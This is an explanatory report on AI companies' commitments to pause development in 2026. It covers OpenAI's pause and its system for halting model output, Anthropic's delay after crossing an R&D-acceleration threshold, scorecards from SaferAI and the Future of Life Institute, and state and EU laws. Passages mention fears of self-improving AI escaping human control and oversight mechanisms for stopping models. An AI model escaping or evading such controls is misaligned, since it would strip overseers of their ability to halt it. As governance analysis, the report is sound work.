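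OpenAI lost eleven days of work to the pause and may also have missed a launch date. On 29 September, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that GPT-6.1 would probably be late. When training resumed, OpenAI ran it without live internet access. The company also described a central system that can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. This gives OpenAI a practical way to pause quickly, whereas the frameworks of 2023 and 2024 were largely written as if companies could already do so.

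### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

Anthropic faced a different sort of threshold that autumn, based on the speed of AI progress instead of a particular dangerous skill. The company can cross it if progress runs at double its usual rate, largely because of AI. In the policy's example, equivalent computing power normally grows ninefold in a year. At the threshold it would grow 81-fold, which is two years of normal growth in one.

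METR tried to measure the acceleration using Anthropic's internal data. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. METR's measure is close to the policy's definition but not identical, because much of research is not well specified, and a model could improve quickly at clearly defined tasks while overall progress sped up by less.

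METR also reviewed the Risk Report that Anthropic had published in August and concluded that it understated the acceleration. The finding is awkward because Anthropic had introduced Risk Reports partly to make up for dropping its promise to pause. But METR could make the criticism only because Anthropic had let it see the data, and outsiders had less access when OpenAI paused. The public could not repeat METR's review because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

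Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold on 10 November, in an amended filing for its stock market listing. The threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, so Anthropic could declare the threshold met based on its expectations, without agreeing with METR about present acceleration.

Under version 3 of the policy, the declaration did not by itself require a pause. Appendix A would have required a delay only if Anthropic had good evidence either that no competitor was close behind or that its competitors were being careful enough. Anthropic seems unlikely to have had the first kind of evidence, because OpenAI was competing so closely, and it seems no more likely to have had the second.

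Karnofsky had thought that crossing the next thresholds under the old policy could hold up Anthropic's development for years. When the company did declare one of its thresholds met, a delay of about six weeks began within three weeks of the declaration, though no rule appears to have required it.

### The delay announced on 30 November

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, according to Amodei's essay, as quoted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Pretraining is the early stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The delay was "at least six weeks", so it could be longer. The headline of another report, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), refers instead to a release. Models already on sale were unaffected.

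Anthropic delayed training its latest model to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects that included alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). In his essay, he describes the company's measures as "voluntary and unilateral".

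*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial". Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for only 11 days, jumped on the news. Karnofsky had predicted that a company pausing alone would look alarmist and help its rivals raise money. One day's trading after a short delay is weak evidence against him, but it suggests that small pauses hurt companies less than they have sometimes implied. Outsiders would struggle to check such a delay because they cannot normally see when a training run begins, though the evaluators who had started working inside Anthropic might be able to.

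The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gave a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), which the group suspects is slightly too low. The estimate is so much shorter than six weeks largely because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff and existing models can keep finding better methods during the delay, and the new model then benefits from them.

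Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop later ones fares better, because it would interrupt that process with each new model. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that keeping to the wait throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement.

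Lifland stresses that these are medians from wide distributions. The group also takes a side in the argument, since it wants AI research paused as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. And its model measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Amodei argued that the delay would give Anthropic better security and alignment methods by the time it began training. A few weeks' work by an extra hundred people could improve those methods even if the capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

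## How outsiders grade the promises and whether they believe them

Outsiders could see little of the pauses and delays of 2026, so most still judge a company by what it publishes. Several groups have turned those judgements into scores. In the earliest attempt, in autumn 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the policies of six leading AI companies with 42 practices that the British government had just recommended, and found that the companies fell short. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve later frameworks without scoring them.

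### AI Lab Watch

Zach Stein-Perlman, who had worked on the 2023 review, ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding. He listed things AI companies could do to make their models safer, then scored how fully each company had done them. The list covered much more than the safety frameworks.

A company's rank depended heavily on the category. In July 2025, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Anthropic 35 percent, OpenAI 32 percent and Google DeepMind 13 percent for sharing information about risks. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 26 percent, on planning for the possibility that dangerous abilities arrive soon and safety proves difficult. Anthropic scored 14 percent in that category and OpenAI scored zero.

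Stein-Perlman had doubts about his own scores. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote that he saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the scores were better than any substitute. He last updated the site on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). That was before Anthropic dropped its unilateral pause commitment, so the scores don't reflect that change.

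### How SaferAI builds a score

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, published its first ratings of AI companies in October 2024. It based them on everything a company had made public, including research papers, and placed Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI. In the 2025 edition, Anthropic led with 35 percent, and OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind, 33 percent to 20. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, said Google had done good safety research but scored low because its policies contained few solid commitments.

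*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) sets out SaferAI's method in full and applies it to twelve companies. Anthropic scored 34 percent, OpenAI 33 and Google DeepMind 20. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026.

The method uses 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They are grouped into four equally weighted parts: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing the risk, and governance. Each criterion gets a score of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent. A company that writes "we will" scores higher than one that writes "we may consider". Two researchers divided the first round of scoring between them, and two more checked the results. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind every score, so a company that disagrees can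 point to the exact line it disputes.

Anthropic's total, for example, is just over 34 percent, the average of its scores for identifying risks (26 percent), analysis (21), reducing risk (41) and governance (49).

Anthropic's 26 percent for identifying risks is a weighted average of three scores. It scored 37.5 percent for its coverage of known risks, which at a weight of 40 percent contributes 15 points. It scored zero for looking for unknown risks, which has a weight of 20 percent. It scored about 28.5 percent for risk modelling (working out step by step how a danger could lead to harm), which at a weight of 40 percent adds 11.4 points, for a total of 26.4.

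In Stelling and colleagues' grading, a company's commitment to pause development if its safeguards fall short makes up only 3.25 percent of the total score. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI each scored 50 percent on this criterion, the highest any company received, and Google DeepMind scored 25 percent or less. The commitment therefore contributed about 1.6 of Anthropic's 34 points. Anthropic's grade was based on version 2.2 of its policy, which still included the commitment.

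### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, relies much more on expert judgement. For its summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings. It used public documents, news reports, safety benchmarks and a questionnaire, which all three companies answered. It then asked seven experts, mostly academics, to grade the companies from A to F in six areas. The experts graded the areas they knew best and decided for themselves which evidence mattered most. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

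One area covers the safety frameworks, and there the institute borrowed SaferAI's headings and some of its evidence. The institute's panel did its own scoring, but the two ratings are still less independent than they look. The table below shows both ratings, with Meta added because the raters disagree about it.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 edition | SaferAI, full paper | Index overall, winter 2025 | Index overall, summer 2026 | Index grade for framework, summer 2026 |
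|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | 34% | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 33% | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | 22% | 21% | D | D+ | C- |

Both raters put Anthropic first and OpenAI second, and neither thinks the leaders are doing well. Both also complain that companies rarely put numbers on their thresholds, that outsiders have little power to check them, and that it is unclear who could stop a release at Google DeepMind.

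SaferAI puts Meta a point ahead of Google DeepMind, while the institute puts Meta well behind. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. Stelling and colleagues say they graded only the written commitments, and Meta's were more explicit about how its models might cause harm and how it would monitor them after release. The other two raters also count safety research, and Google DeepMind does more of it.

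SaferAI and the institute also treat OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group differently. SaferAI gave OpenAI 90 percent for having such a committee and 50 percent for how far the committee could challenge management. The institute's reviewers focused on the power of OpenAI's leaders to overrule the committee, and the institute recommended removing that power. The power to overrule matters more than the committee's existence in judging whether OpenAI would really pause.

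### What the scores can and cannot detect

A company's SaferAI score would not change if the company broke every promise in its framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this and cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without the test results it had promised to share. They also do not judge whether a threshold is set at the right level, so a company could define one precisely, set it far too high and still score well.

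The institute judges companies' conduct mostly from what they disclose, and acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It can't assess how well a company protects its model weights, for instance, because companies rarely publish that information. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) warned that the grades do not certify how safely a model performs in use. The evidence for the summer index also stops at 3 June 2026, two months before OpenAI's first pause over Astra.

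A company can raise its score by promising less, provided it is clear about what it still promises. If Anthropic had deleted its pause commitment from version 2.2 and added a reasonably detailed process for finding unknown risks, SaferAI's weights would have cut its score by 1.6 points for the first change and raised it by 2.5 for the second, assuming the new process scored 50 percent. That may be defensible as a measure of risk management, since a pause is only one of many tools. But the total is a poor measure of a company's commitment to pausing, and anyone interested in that would need to check the one criterion that covers it.

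Graders do lower scores when promises become vaguer. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework replaced version 2.0's threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI progress with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It also stopped naming the three internal councils responsible for oversight. SaferAI lowered several of the company's scores and complained that, without a public explanation, nobody could tell whether the company had learned something or was backing away. By contrast, Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it dropped its unilateral commitment.

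That change had no visible effect on Anthropic's overall grade. The company scored 2.67 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published before version 3.0, and 2.66 in the summer index, published after it. Its grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B-. But one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to the company was to reverse it.

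The most likely explanation is that the reviewers gave Anthropic credit for what it added, since they praised its detailed thresholds and its provisions for outside review of its Risk Reports. The panel had also gained a member, but individual grades are confidential, so it is impossible to know how much that mattered. The letter grade did not reflect the reviewers' sharpest criticism, and a reader who looked only at the table would have concluded that Anthropic's promises had improved.

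The reviewers thought that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their pause commitments, some by making safeguards depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), this meant that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement.

### Do people believe the companies?

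Surveys of the public tend to ask about trust in AI companies generally. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults how much confidence they had in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 59 percent had little or none. So did 55 percent of the 1,013 AI experts whom Pew surveyed separately. The question did not mention pauses or safety frameworks, which many of the adults had probably never heard of. Pew asked it before any of the three companies added their competitor clauses, between October 2024 and April 2025, so those clauses cannot explain the distrust.

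People who follow the frameworks closely have made more specific predictions. Williams and Freund thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause even under its old policy, and Karnofsky doubted that any leading company would have paused for long. The pauses and delays of 2026 lasted from under two weeks to at least six weeks, which fits Karnofsky's view fairly well.

*The MisAnthropic Statement*, the most prominent expression of distrust, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public. It accuses the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

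The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI, led the effort. In its announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center described the signatories as a rare coalition. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl and the mathematician Peter Scholze. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, also highlighted Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who argues for accelerating AI development. The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

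The statement is a limited measure of trust in pause commitments. The signatories chose themselves, and the text they signed also covers Anthropic's lobbying and ambitions. Someone like Verdon may object to quite different things from someone who wants AI development stopped. The word "quietly" is also hard to reconcile with the long public explanation that came with version 3.0, though it may better fit the smaller revisions of 2025.

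Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after his institute ranked Anthropic first. These positions are consistent, because the ranking compared companies with one another and the highest grade was a C+.

Investors seem to have been untroubled. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering ever, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The offering is evidence that investors expect Anthropic to make money, and some may have bought shares because they did not expect a long pause.

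Some outsiders trust the companies more, but usually on commitments narrower than a promise to stop. Williams and Freund preferred Anthropic's new policy partly because they thought the company was more likely to keep it. The index reviewers had some praise for Anthropic's and OpenAI's published whistleblower policies, which give staff a way to report breaches of the framework, but were less convinced by OpenAI's record of handling complaints.

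By the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed having the option to slow or pause development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The institute pointed out that these positions all depended on other companies, in several countries, stopping at the same time. None of the companies had offered to go first or said what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide, so an outsider could believe their statements and still not expect a pause.

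### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could rely less on trust if they saw what employees see. Amodei wants the law to require outside evaluators working inside AI companies, and Anthropic has started to host some. Unlike any of the raters, someone with an employee's access to internal messages, test results and computing records could check whether a training run had stopped and what reasons staff gave for stopping it.

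METR was able to criticise Anthropic's August Risk Report because it had access to internal data. Early access would also help at OpenAI, where the institute found that outside testing finished only after staff had been using the model widely for some time.

A company that invites evaluators in can also limit what they publish. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve companies a score of zero on committing to let outside evaluators report without interference. The index reviewers also worried that some companies pay the people who test their models. Even a fully independent evaluator cannot stop a training run. At most, evaluators can make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it has paused, or to ignore a threshold unnoticed.

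### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, about what OpenAI took in every 20 minutes at its second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion. The law turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, at least while the promise stands. But companies set their own thresholds, and the law gives the state no power to order a pause, only to seek a fine if a company promises to pause and carries on.

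A company can also avoid breaking its promise by rewriting it first. SB 53 requires the company to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, but the company does not need anyone's permission. Anthropic could therefore have lawfully dropped its unilateral pause commitment even if SB 53 had covered it.

SB 53 may not have covered Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which Stelling and colleagues found less comprehensive than the RSP. In the RSP, Anthropic calls the policy a "voluntary framework" and says it always meant it to be a "living document". If a dispute reached court, Anthropic could argue that only the compliance framework counts.

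New York's RAISE Act originally came closer to requiring a pause. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's SB 53, and both laws mainly hold companies to their own written commitments. The RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

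The EU's AI Act is stronger. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the code, a developer should not go ahead with a model unless it has judged the risks acceptable. The developer largely decides which risks are acceptable, and it can revise the framework as long as it sends the AI Office the new version. But since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the EU market and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. It could use these powers to hold back a release in Europe, although stopping a training run in California would be much harder.

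Courts could read the frameworks in different ways, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation under SB 53. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for a model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. The two sides disagreed over an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. That November, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control, which may give courts another reason to examine how the companies manage risk.

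The US government has shown that it can force a halt without any of these laws. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model in June 2026, within days of its release. The department used its power over exports and cited national security. Anthropic could not have avoided the order by rewriting its policy.
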